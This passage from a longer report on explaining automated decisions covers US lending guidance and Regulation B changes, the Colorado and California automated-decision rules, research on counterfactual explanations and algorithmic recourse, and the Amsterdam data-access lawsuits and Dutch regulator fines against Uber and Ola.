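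The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (CFPB, 2025) gives three reasons: the bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it was cutting back its own enforcement, and nobody had good grounds to rely on documents that were generally not binding.

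Its last reason also limits the damage. The circulars interpreted the law and did not create the duty, which remains in the statute, Regulation B and the commentary. Borrowers and state attorneys general can still argue that the circulars read these correctly, and NCLC (2025), the National Consumer Law Center, has published advice for lawyers on how to use the withdrawn documents in court. Borrowers have lost a federal regulator that announces how it reads the rule for machine learning and threatens to enforce it. (A trade column, Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the bureau restated the duty in May 2026 in a "Circular 2026-03". The number and the content are so close to the 2022 circular that this is probably a slip.)

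Other withdrawals on the same day may matter more for the borrower with the stranger's debt. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* also lists the bureau's 2022 circular on the reasonable investigation of disputes and its 2021 opinion on name-only matching, which is assigning records to people by name alone.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

In April 2026 the bureau amended Regulation B itself, effective 21 July. According to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the rule removes the "effects test", narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricts special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* points out that the rule does not change the requirements for adverse action notices and record keeping.

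Under the effects test, a borrower could challenge a neutral-looking rule that harmed one group more than others, such as a deduction for certain postcodes. The lender then had to show a legitimate business need that it could not meet as well in a less harmful way. The amended Regulation B recognises only intentional discrimination, which includes deliberately using a neutral factor as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. A refused borrower may therefore still learn that their postcode counted against them, but for an ordinary personal loan, the regulation no longer supports a claim based on the rule's effects. The Fair Housing Act still allows such claims for mortgages, and some states' laws allow them for other credit.

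The bureau argues that the ECOA's text does not provide for claims about effects. NCLC replies that the Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics, that Congress modelled the ban on employment law as the Supreme Court had interpreted it in 1971, and that regulators of both parties accepted the effects test for about 50 years. The history favours NCLC, but the wording is less clear. In 2015 the Supreme Court tied such claims to statutes whose text refers to the consequences of actions, and "on the basis of" doesn't plainly do so.

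In their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other groups ask a federal court in Washington to strike the rule down. In November the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions, PYMNTS reported.

### Colorado

Until recently, few Americans outside lending and the other uses of consumer reports could demand an explanation of an automated decision. Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act extends the duty to explain to employment, housing, education, insurance, health care and government benefits, and also covers lending. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act covers any system that "materially influences" a decision, so having a person approve the result does not remove the duty, though it can under Article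 22 of the GDPR.

According to Levi and Ghaemmaghami's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, within 30 days of an adverse outcome, which can be a refusal or materially worse pay or prices, a deployer must describe the decision and the system's part in it in plain language and explain the person's rights. The person can ask for the personal data behind the decision, have factual errors corrected and request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the result. Deployers must also keep records for three years, including which version of the system they used. Those records could show that a model had been swapped, but the Act gives the person no right to see them.

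According to Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, the Act requires banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and to let them correct it. This goes further than the FCRA's right to a copy of a bureau's report, because it also covers the lender's own calculations from bank statements, which can be wrong too.

Colorado's Department of Law adopted the detailed rules on 19 November. Staney's *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (2026) reports from the adopted text that the rules presume a score or ranking materially influenced a decision if the deployer looked at it before or while deciding. The deployer has to prove otherwise, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling a borrower may have to dispute the lender's account of how strongly it relied on a score. The rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection, and specify when a company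 may decline a human review (PYMNTS, *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*, 2026).

Colorado's new law replaces a 2024 act, the first comprehensive state law on AI, which never took effect. It drops that act's requirements that companies take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, assess their systems' impact every year and run a risk-management programme. The 2024 act would also have required companies to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, while the new law requires a description of the decision and the technology's role. Depending on how companies interpret this, a rejected job applicant could learn that a program ranked them low without learning why.

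Industry critics argued that the 2024 act was unworkable, would stifle innovation and would burden small companies most. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal government moved to join the case. The Trump administration argues that duties to prevent algorithmic discrimination harm American competitiveness and force developers to consider race and sex. The argument for the old duties is that a single applicant cannot detect a pattern of discrimination across thousands of others, and the 2024 act made companies look for it.

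The argument has continued under the new Act. The privacy group EPIC and two allies urged the state in October to adopt stronger rules. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected that the draft went beyond the statute and gave companies too little time, and asked for at least twelve months after the final rules.

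Enforcement is the weakest part of the Act for an individual. Only the attorney general can bring a case, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually first give the company 60 days to fix the violation. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. If an employer ignores a rejected applicant's request for review, the applicant can complain to the attorney general but cannot sue under the Act.

### California

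California's rules on automated decisions, made under the state's consumer privacy law, also start to apply on 1 January 2027. They require businesses to tell people before using automated technology for significant decisions, to explain its logic and the outcome on request, and in many cases to let people opt out. The rules cover fewer decisions than Colorado's because they concern only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*, the privacy law also applies only to certain businesses, so many systems fall outside the rules.

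Colorado's Act also applies to several kinds of data that California's rules exempt, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026). California exempts much of the information that federal financial-privacy law covers, the kind lenders collect from applicants. Californians turned down by a lender will therefore still depend mainly on the adverse action notice.

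## Counterfactual explanations

In its notice to a refused borrower, an American lender can cite income as a reason but need not say how much income would have been enough. A counterfactual explanation gives that figure. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change to their record that would have changed the decision. In their example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused the loan because their income was £30,000 a year and would have approved it at £45,000, without disclosing anything else about its model.

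Wachter and Mittelstadt had argued that the GDPR does not require explanations of individual decisions, but they still wanted people to get them. They proposed that companies give a counterfactual to anyone who requests one, after favourable decisions as well as refusals, whether or not an employee took part in the decision.

The case for counterfactual explanations is strong. A neural network can have more than ten million learned numbers, while people can hold about seven items in working memory, so a full account of the network would help almost nobody. A counterfactual fits in one sentence, which reveals too little for a competitor to copy the model. A lender can compute it with the same kind of software that trained the model. People can understand it without training, and Huang and Grote cite psychological research that children start to reason this way about the past sometime between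 the ages of five and twelve.

A counterfactual mainly helps someone who suspects a mistake by showing them where to look. A company may hold tens of thousands of entries about a customer, and the right to correct wrong ones is of little use if the customer has to check them all. Wachter and colleagues see the counterfactual as a guide for checking one's own data. An applicant who reads that an income of £45,000 would have been enough will notice if the recorded £30,000 is wrong. The Court of Justice later made a similar suggestion, that people could be told how different data would have changed the result.

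### Finding the smallest change

Let x be the person's actual record, f the model and y′ the score the person needed. A program searches for an altered record x′ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is the squared gap between the altered record's score and the needed score, multiplied by a weight λ. It pushes the search towards the desired outcome. The second part, d, is the distance between the altered record and the real one, and it keeps the answer close to the person's own situation. The program starts with a small λ and raises it until the gap is close to zero.

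Inputs come in different units, so Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that input usually varies:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of input k, is the median of the distances between each person's value for that input and the median value.

Suppose that, in the loan example, the program divides changes in income by 500 euros and changes in debt payments by 150 euros. The applicant could get approval by raising income from 2,000 to 2,584 euros, a distance of 584 ÷ 500, or about 1.17, or by cutting debt payments from 700 to 250 euros, a distance of 3. With λ at 0.01, the penalty for leaving the record unchanged is only 0.01 × 9² = 0.81. This is less than 1.17, so the program would not go all the way to approval. With λ at 1, the penalty is 81, so the program would move the record much closer to approval.

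The formula breaks down for the missed payment. Most applicants have none, so the median is zero, the median deviation is zero too, and nobody can divide by zero. The lender's programmer has to pick a number. With 1, deleting the missed payment is a distance of 1, which makes it the smallest change. With 0.5 the distance is 2, and the program reports the income of 2,584 euros instead. The applicant will never see this setting, and it determines whether they hear about the stranger's debt. (For a yes-or-no decision, the program must also accept any score of 50 or more. Read literally, the formula treats the 56 that the applicant would get without the missed payment as six points off target.)

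Adding up absolute changes tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs, which makes them easier to read. Wachter and colleagues tested different distances on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and admission test score. With a plain squared distance, the program proposed an impossible grade average of 8.4 for one student. With the distance above, it left the grade averages of all five example students unchanged. It changed their test scores and, for the two black students, their race. One of them would have got an average prediction if they had been white and had a test score of 33.5, which is direct evidence that the model used race. An explanation that leaves race out doesn't show that the model ignored it, only that some other change would also have worked.

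### Several true answers to one refusal

The lender in the loan example could truthfully give any of these explanations:

| The lender would have accepted the applicant with | Score |
|---|---|
| no missed payment | 56 |
| an income of 2,584 euros instead of 2,000 | 50 |
| debt payments of 250 euros instead of 700 | 50 |

Only the first explanation exposes the false record. An applicant who receives one of the others will check a correct figure and find nothing wrong.

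A single decision can have several counterfactual explanations. Huang and Grote call this the Rashomon problem, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. They describe a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whose bank has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. If the bank tells her what ratio would have been low enough, she can see that her real ratio already is. But nothing ensures that she gets that explanation rather than one about her savings.

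The wording can matter as much as the choice of input. In one version of the loan example, the applicant's file is correct but the program divides debt payments by the income left after paying them. If the lender said it would have accepted a debt ratio of 50%, the applicant, whose ratio is 35%, would know that something had gone wrong. If the lender instead said it would have accepted debt payments of 667 euros rather than 700, that would also be true, but the applicant would seem to have narrowly missed the cutoff.

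For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommended giving people several different counterfactuals. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) separates explanations that state necessary reasons from those that state sufficient ones, and finds that nearly all existing programs still produce a single type of sufficient reason. For example, an income of 2,584 euros is sufficient for the loan but not necessary, because the applicant could also get it without earning more.

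### From explanation to advice

Much of the later research has focused on recourse, which means getting a better decision next time. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano give it a moral basis, arguing that people can plan their lives only if they can work out how to avoid or reverse unfavourable decisions.

The nearest counterfactual may be useless as advice, because it can require a change the person can't make, such as becoming younger. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018) therefore search a list of changes the person could make. For an applicant with features x, they look for the easiest change a such that the model accepts x + a. Education can go up but not down, for example, and age can't be changed. If no allowed change works, their method proves it, so a lender can find out in advance which applicants have no way to get accepted by its model. If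 several work, the applicant gets a list of them.

Ustun and colleagues used 30,000 credit card records to measure what refused people would have to change to get approved. Some models gave everyone a way to get approved, while others with nearly the same accuracy gave certain people none. Across the models, the distance that a typical refused person had to move at least one input rose from 20 percentiles to 39. Some people had no way to get approved because one input recorded whether they had ever defaulted, which they couldn't change. A lender could give them a way by recording only recent defaults. In a second dataset, the researchers left people under 35 out of the training data, and the change that a typical young adult needed rose from 14 percentiles to 66.

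This refinement can make things worse for the borrower with the stranger's debt. Nobody can undo a missed payment, so a lender that considers only feasible actions would leave missed payments out of the search and send advice about income and debts. In one experiment, Ustun and colleagues let the number of late payments change. The list of changes for a 28-year-old then included having one payment 60 to 89 days late instead of none, apparently because the model had learned to count such a delay in a person's favour.

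Another refinement accounts for how one change can cause others. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, describe a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their bank balance reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000 falls short by $25,000. By the usual method, they would need to earn $100,000 or save another $5,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, which is enough to reach the threshold (85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000).

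Income and the debt ratio are also linked in the loan example. When income rises and debt payments stay at 700 euros, the ratio falls. A program that treats the two as unrelated would hold the ratio at 35% and give the applicant an income target of 2,900 euros, which is 316 euros more than they need.

On a set of German credit records, Karimi and colleagues compared the two approaches for 50 people whom the model had rejected. Following the older kind of advice took on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. For one 32-year-old man, the older method's advice was to wait six years, and the newer method's was to wait one year and borrow $800 less. The percentages depend on how the researchers measured effort and on their assumptions about which inputs affect which. To use the newer method, a lender would need a causal model of its applicants' finances, which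 it rarely has. The survey *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, though a later method succeeds with high probability if its users know at least which inputs influence which.

Wachter and colleagues deliberately left out causes because they thought accurate causal models were too hard to build and explain, and unnecessary for people checking their data. This is a good argument when the goal is to find errors, since a typing mistake in someone's income does not change their savings, but a poor one when the goal is to give advice, since a real raise also affects how much they save.

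A person who follows advice also relies on assumptions that they may not notice. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account who learns that $14,000 would have got her the loan. She plans to save for two years, assuming that $15,000 would also be enough and that being 34 won't matter. With a complex model, either assumption could be false. Günther and colleagues want lenders to send a card explaining when the advice holds. Their sample card, for a model trained on German credit data, advises the applicant to save 100 marks. According to the card, the advice holds as long as the savings stay above that sum and the applicant does not open a checking account, but a new job or another dependant could change the result. The checking account condition is strange, and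 an applicant who didn't know about it might break it. The model in this sample is a decision tree, which is much easier to analyse than the models for which people would most need such a card.

### Advice that goes out of date

*Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) describes an applicant who works hard to follow a lender's advice and is then refused again because the lender has retrained its model. The same paper cites experiments in which advice failed after researchers retrained a model, changing only its random starting point. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) set out a direct test in which researchers generate advice with one model, train a new model on later or corrected data, and count how many of the recommended profiles the new model still rejects.

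One response is to build in a safety margin. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced a method that looks for advice that would still work if the model shifted somewhat. The margin means the applicant has to make a bigger change. If the borrower in the loan example wants to score 55 instead of 50, in case the pass mark rises, they need an income of about 2,949 euros instead of 2,584. If they only cut their debts, they would have to reduce them from 700 euros a month to zero. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) cites theoretical results showing that this trade-off between advice that is easy to follow and advice that stays valid is general.

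A margin also fails when conditions drift in one direction, as *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) shows, although estimating the trend from past data helps to some extent. The advice itself can cause drift. The same paper gives the example of a university that favours applicants whose families own many books. An applicant could improve their chances by buying a crate of 1,000 books without learning anything. If many people did this, books would no longer predict much, the university's next model would give them little weight, and later buyers would gain nothing. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) addresses this by requiring that anyone the original model would accept after following the advice also be accepted by the model retrained on people who followed it, however many of them there are.

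Wachter and colleagues offered a simpler solution. The lender could keep the old model for that applicant, or promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant meets the stated condition within a set time. This shifts all the risk from the applicant to the lender, which might have to lend during a recession on terms set in a boom. A six-month promise would cost the lender little, but it wouldn't help someone who needs two years to save.

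None of this affects a person who only wants to show that the past decision was wrong, as long as the lender computed the counterfactual at the time or kept the old model.

### What the lender doesn't know

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, doubt that a lender can choose useful advice for someone whose life it knows little about. They make the same criticism of American reason notices, since both kinds of explanation include only a few of the inputs.

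Some objections to counterfactual explanations concern what their advice leaves out. An applicant told that they need a higher income may change jobs to get one, not knowing that the model also counts years with the same employer, and end up no closer to approval. The advice also leaves out the applicant's other interests. Someone offered a job with better health insurance would be foolish to turn it down for the sake of a credit score. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving loans, so a careful borrower may learn how to qualify for an expensive loan and never find out that a different change would have got them a cheap one.

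The distance measure raises a similar problem. Based on their own customers' data, one lender might treat $5,000 of income as equivalent to one more year in a job, while another might use $10,000. They would then give the same person different explanations, and neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for that person.

A lender could tailor its advice by asking about applicants' health, families and plans. Barocas and colleagues call the result an autonomy paradox, because people would have to give up their privacy to get an explanation meant to respect their autonomy. People do tell lawyers such things, but lawyers, unlike lenders, have a legal duty to act in their clients' interest. A company that may profit from the choice would therefore decide which true explanation to give.

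Giving people many explanations, or letting them try out changes, would take that power away. Credit Karma, an American personal finance company, already offers a simulator that shows how changes might affect a credit score. But each exact answer reveals a little about the model. The model in the loan example is so simple that anyone who knew its general form could work out the lender's rule from three borderline cases, including one without a missed payment. Ustun and colleagues mention a campaign in Germany to reconstruct the SCHUFA credit score from data that volunteers contributed. Larger models would take far more answers to reconstruct, so this objection is weakest for the models that are hardest to understand.

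Barocas and colleagues suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations, and that lawmakers should consider giving lenders a duty like a lawyer's. They also ask for research on what people do with the explanations. Two user studies have since tested part of this. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot with 20 online workers on whether the usual technical measures of quality match people's preferences, followed by a study in which 41 people spent two days on realistic credit applications. The paper proposes that people first rule out changes they find unacceptable, then choose the closest of the rest, weighted by what matters to them. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026), each participant rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals on five qualities, including how satisfying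 they were.

Both studies measure which explanations people like. Participants who rate an explanation about an invented borrower have no records of their own to compare it with, so the ratings can't show whether people would catch a false entry. Participants might well rate the explanation about an income of 2,584 euros higher than the one about the missed payment, because the income figure gives the borrower something to aim for.

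### Looking forward and looking back

Huang and Grote argue that people need different explanations for recourse and for contesting a decision. A person seeking recourse accepts that the decision was sound and trusts the advice on how to get a better one in future. A person contesting a past decision suspects a mistake, and the relationship is adversarial because the deployer may prefer that they don't find it. The inputs useful for recourse are those the person can change, whereas a complaint often rests on things nobody can change, such as race, age or a payment that somebody else missed.

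Huang and Grote illustrate this with Kenji, a rejected job applicant. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but he would also have got the job if he had been white. Under the original proposal, he would learn only about the experience. Huang and Grote think he should also be able to demand a review because of the counterfactual about race, even if the distance formula treats it as a large change, because the employer should not use race at all. The same reasoning applies to the loan, where the stranger's missed payment is a ground for complaint wherever the lender's program ranks it.

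A counterfactual is sometimes only part of the evidence. In the United States, employers rejected Kyle Behm for low-skilled service jobs after he took a personality test. To build a discrimination case, he needed to show that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his bipolar disorder caused his low score and that it did not affect his work, which he could support with reports from earlier jobs. Another applicant with the same score and the same counterfactual, but no reports, might have no case.

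Ruling out discrimination also takes many counterfactuals. A model might reject a black woman, and still reject her if she were a white woman or a black man, but accept her if she were a white man. Someone has to check every combination of changes, which takes 7 checks for three protected characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people put a limited number of their own questions to the model, with help from a case worker who knows the system. Behm could have asked about the personality test and then about his race. The limit protects the privacy of people in the training data and makes the model harder to reconstruct. The proposal would work well for someone who suspects that a particular factor affected the decision. The borrower with the stranger's debt has no such suspicion and would probably ask about income and debts. They would learn more from seeing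 their record. Applicants would also have to trust the answers, unless the lender could prove it had computed them honestly.

Huang and Grote treat whether a lender should use a model at all as a separate question, which experts settle for all applicants together by testing whether the model is reliable and fair. They cite an opposing view from Dishaw (2025), who holds that justifying a decision means giving the reasons for that particular decision. On that view, certifying that the lender's model predicts repayment well would not justify refusing a particular borrower, and the lender would owe the borrower reasons even if it had made no mistake.

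Counterfactuals are a doubtful way to meet such a duty. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation chosen for being easy to act on can hide the factor that weighed most in the decision, and can lead people to think they controlled the outcome. In the loan example, the missed payment lost the applicant more points than their debts did. A lender that mentioned only the income of 2,584 euros would have left out the largest deduction.

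## Drivers' lawsuits for their data

Drivers for the ride-hailing platforms Uber and Ola have gone to court in Amsterdam to get the records behind decisions about them, because people usually cannot confirm a company's explanation of its own decision. With these records, a driver can redo the platform's calculations instead of trusting its explanation.

Suppose a platform closes the account of any driver whose average rating is below 4.5 stars, and it tells one driver that her average is 4.44. She obtains her ratings and finds 86 with five stars and 14 with one star, which do average 4.44. But the software saved two of the one-star ratings twice, which she can see because each duplicate has the same time, to the second, as the original. Without the duplicates her average is 4.51, so the platform should have left her account open. She would not have found the mistake from a reason code such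 as "low customer ratings" or from a counterfactual explanation that an average of 4.5 would have been enough, though both would have been true.

The platform also supplies the records, so the driver still has to trust it to some extent. But false records are easier to detect than a false explanation, because the driver can compare the listed trips and payments with her bank statements, her phone's location history and any screenshots she took. Ratings are harder to check, since nobody outside the platform has a copy.

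### How an access request works

People can make an access request under Article 15 of the GDPR without giving a reason, whether or not a computer made a decision about them. The organisation normally has a month to answer and can't charge for the first copy. Article 20 also lets people receive the data they provided in a structured, machine-readable file, which they can load into a spreadsheet or give to someone else. The right to the logic of a decision is narrower, so a platform that can show an employee made the decision may have to hand over the data but not the logic.

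Uber drivers could request their data through a form in the app. *Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber* (2023), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined Uber 10 million euros, lists the steps for reaching the form. A driver had to open the menu, choose "Help", "Account and app issues", "Legal concerns", "Request your personal Uber data" and "Submit a privacy inquiry", and then log in. Uber objected that the GDPR sets no maximum number of steps and that long menus are awkward on a phone. The regulator accepted that layered menus can help, but thought drivers would not expect to find a privacy right under headings like these. Uber ended this breach in February 2022 by adding a privacy page to the app.

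Drivers who found the form received CSV files, which store tables as text with commas between the values. Spreadsheet programs in France and the Netherlands, where the comma is the decimal sign, do not always split this text into columns, and Uber did not explain how to fix that. Its notes on what the values meant were only in English. Uber answered, correctly, that CSV files are better for analysis than PDFs, and added that French drivers have to take an exam that includes basic English. The regulator pointed out that candidates can make up for a poor English score in other parts of the exam.

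Platforms usually give drivers data they would already recognise, such as account details, trips, payments and copies of documents. They are more reluctant to disclose what they have inferred about a driver, such as a fraud score, and how they use it. Individual ratings are harder to disclose because they are also data about passengers. The Amsterdam lawsuits were mainly about these ratings, the inferences and how platforms use them.

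### The 2021 rulings

The drivers worked in the United Kingdom and had the support of the App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers get their data. They sued in Amsterdam because the companies responsible for their data, Uber B.V. and Ola Netherlands, are Dutch. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled on three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola.

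In one Uber case and the Ola case, the drivers wanted the data to prove that they were employees. They argued that the more the software controlled their work, the more their relationship with the company looked like employment. *The Ola & Uber judgments* (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) explains why the court mostly refused to order the companies to disclose how the software worked. The drivers had not shown that Uber's matching of drivers with passengers had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The court reached the same conclusion about Ola's trip assignment, earnings profiles and detection of irregularities.

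The exception was Ola's system of deductions, which automatically took money from drivers for trips the software classed as invalid. The court held that this significantly affected drivers because it changed what Ola owed them under their contract. It ordered Ola to disclose the "main assessment criteria and their role in the automated decision", so that the drivers could check whether the processing was correct and lawful. As far as Gellert and his colleagues knew, no European court had recognised such a right before.

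The drivers had more success in getting data. Ola had to provide the information it used to create the earnings profile and fraud score, along with anonymised passenger ratings, according to Eurofound's *Ola does not need to provide further information or data to drivers*. The court refused a request for all personal data as too general, and did not make Ola change the format of its files. Uber also had to hand over anonymised ratings, as Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reports. A driver can recompute an average from anonymous ratings. But the driver in the example above could find the duplicates only if each rating came with its time, and to answer a passenger's complaint she would need to know which trip it was about.

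In the third case, Uber had deactivated four drivers over alleged fraud, meaning that it closed their accounts and sent them no more work. Uber told the court that its software only flags suspicious behaviour, and that an account is closed when two employees of its risk team agree, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* summary of the ruling. The drivers did not dispute this, and Dutch civil courts treat undisputed statements as proven, so the court found that the decisions were not solely automated and refused the drivers access to the logic behind them. It did order Uber to give two of the drivers the data behind the accusation.

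This was a poor test of whether the employees had really reviewed anything. A deactivated driver in London cannot know what happened in an office abroad, so Uber's undisputed account decided the case. (In April 2021 the same court ordered Uber to reinstate several dismissed drivers, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. Uber had not defended that case, so it did not test Uber's account either.)

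### The appeals of April 2023

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three cases and granted most of what the drivers had asked for. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings by the legal scholar Metikoš (2023), the court refused one driver's request.

The court examined Uber's risk team much more closely this time. Uber said that team members in Kraków had manually investigated every alert. The court found that Uber had not shown these investigations to be much more than symbolic, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the deactivation ruling. The court had seen no example of the team talking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. The summary contradicts this reasoning at the end, where it gives the outcome as meaningful human intervention in all cases, but Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court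 of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) confirms that the court rejected Uber's defence. The deactivated drivers won access to the data behind the decisions, in enough detail to check whether it was accurate.

The other Uber ruling covered the software that matches drivers with passengers and the software that sets trip prices in advance. The Ola ruling covered the earnings profile, the fraud score and the allocation of trips. In both, the court held that the companies had wrongly rejected the drivers' requests. According to Metikoš, the court required the companies to explain the logic of a decision by naming the factors and their respective weights "at an aggregated level", and the information must be complete enough for the driver to understand the reasons.

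Aggregated weights are of limited use for checking a fare. A driver who learns that demand counts for more than distance knows roughly how the system works but can't recompute the pay for a particular trip. A driver who asked today could also rely on the Court of Justice's later ruling in the Dun & Bradstreet case, which goes further.

Uber and Ola also argued that the information would expose their trade secrets. The court found that this didn't justify withholding everything, because the companies could disclose part of the information and still protect the rest. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the data-access ruling, the court also rejected PDFs as a format for portable data, in contrast to the 2021 ruling, and gave Uber a month to comply or face a penalty. Drivers who receive their trip records as a PDF have to copy out the figures before they can add them up.

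The court held that the right to information about a decision's logic covers only solely automated decisions, relying partly on the English and French versions of the GDPR. Metikoš disagrees. The GDPR requires information about the logic "at least in those cases", which could mean that the right extends to other cases, and the Austrian regulator took this broader view in 2020. He worries about decisions that an employee formally makes but in which the software's recommendation is crucial. The worry is reasonable, because a platform could avoid explaining its software by adding a brief human check. The Kraków finding reduces this danger, but only for drivers who can afford to challenge the quality of the check in court.

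In October 2023, more than two and a half years after the first judgments, a court found that Uber had not given the drivers everything the appeal ruling required and owed 584,000 euros in penalty payments, Eurofound reports. The penalty shows that the court could enforce its order, but a deactivated driver needs the evidence within weeks, while it is still possible to get the job back.

### The fine for automated deactivations

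A group of French drivers complained to a regulator, which was cheaper than suing. The human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme filed the complaint with CNIL, the French data protection authority, in June 2020, at first for 21 drivers and eventually for 172. CNIL passed the case to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters are in Amsterdam. The complaint led to the 10 million euro fine for obstructing access requests and, in 2024, to a 290 million euro fine for sending drivers' data to the United States.

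On 21 August 2026 the Dutch authority announced a third fine in the same affair, of 824,990,000 euros, for deactivations between 2018 and 2022. It is the second-largest GDPR fine so far, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The authority found that two kinds of decision were unlawful. Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. It also blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases permanently. Both counted as solely automated decisions because no human intervened at all, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions.

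Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It says that a person reviewed every permanent deactivation, that drivers could dispute a suspension, and that the fraud suspensions were usually brief. Even a brief suspension can be expensive for someone who rents a car by the week. Uber also says that few drivers were affected, since it deactivated only 126 in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers one year and excludes the fraud suspensions, which may have been far more common. The regulator has not published a total, so it is unclear how many drivers were affected.

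The regulator and Uber disagree about whether anyone looked at a case before Uber closed an account permanently. A log of when the software raised the alert, when an employee opened the file and when the account closed would largely settle the question. If the account closed four seconds after the alert, nobody reviewed the case. Drivers may be able to get such logs through access requests. In a case about a Finnish bank, the Court of Justice held in 2023 that people can learn when and why an organisation's staff consulted their data, though usually not the employees' names.

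Uber has appealed and is still fighting the two earlier fines, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The regulator says Uber has since stopped the practice. None of the money goes to the drivers, who would have to claim compensation separately. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek their data, told Reuters it is preparing a class action to do so.

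The French drivers' requests therefore had a large effect even where the answers were unusable, because Uber's poor handling of the requests became part of the case against it. But the regulator took more than six years to address the deactivations, and an individual driver cannot learn from its decision whether the software was right about a particular detour.

### The claim over dynamic pay

In September 2026 the foundation Worker Info Exchange International filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court. The action covers drivers in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*. The foundation's central claim is that Uber's software breaches Article 22 of the GDPR by setting drivers' pay and allocating trips through solely automated decisions. It also accuses Uber of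 unlawfully using drivers' data to train its models and of sending data abroad without the required safeguards. It wants compensation and an order to stop the alleged breaches.

The economics consultancy Oxera estimated the loss for the claimants, using driver data. It found that affected drivers in the UK had earned on average £5,300 a year less since 2021, and that their hourly pay had fallen by £3.44 after inflation. For the Netherlands it found a loss of €7,500 a year since 2022 and a fall of €7.15 an hour. These estimates are one side's evidence and depend on a guess about what drivers would have earned under the old rates. Pay might also have fallen because more drivers were competing for the same passengers. Uber denies the claims. When it made its commission variable in the UK in 2022, it said that this would better match the supply of drivers with demand.

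The drivers' case depends largely on whether a price counts as a decision with a significant effect. Getting £1.50 less for one trip matters little, but the same difference on 3,500 trips a year adds up to £5,250. The 2023 appeal ruling helps the claimants because the court held that only decisions covered by Article 22 come with a right to the logic, yet found that Uber had wrongly refused requests about its pricing software. However, a price that Uber must explain can still be lawful. Article 22 makes an exception for automated decisions that are necessary to perform a contract, and Uber can argue that its pricing qualifies because no employee could price millions of trips by hand. Drivers could still contest the result under this exception.

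Contesting a price is harder than contesting a deactivation. The driver with the duplicated ratings could compare her average with a cutoff, but a driver paid £9.40 for a trip has no stated rule under which the pay should have been £11. Even a complete record of the trip would therefore not show that the pay was wrong. The claimants ask the court to make Uber show how it calculates pay, which would at least give drivers a calculation to test.

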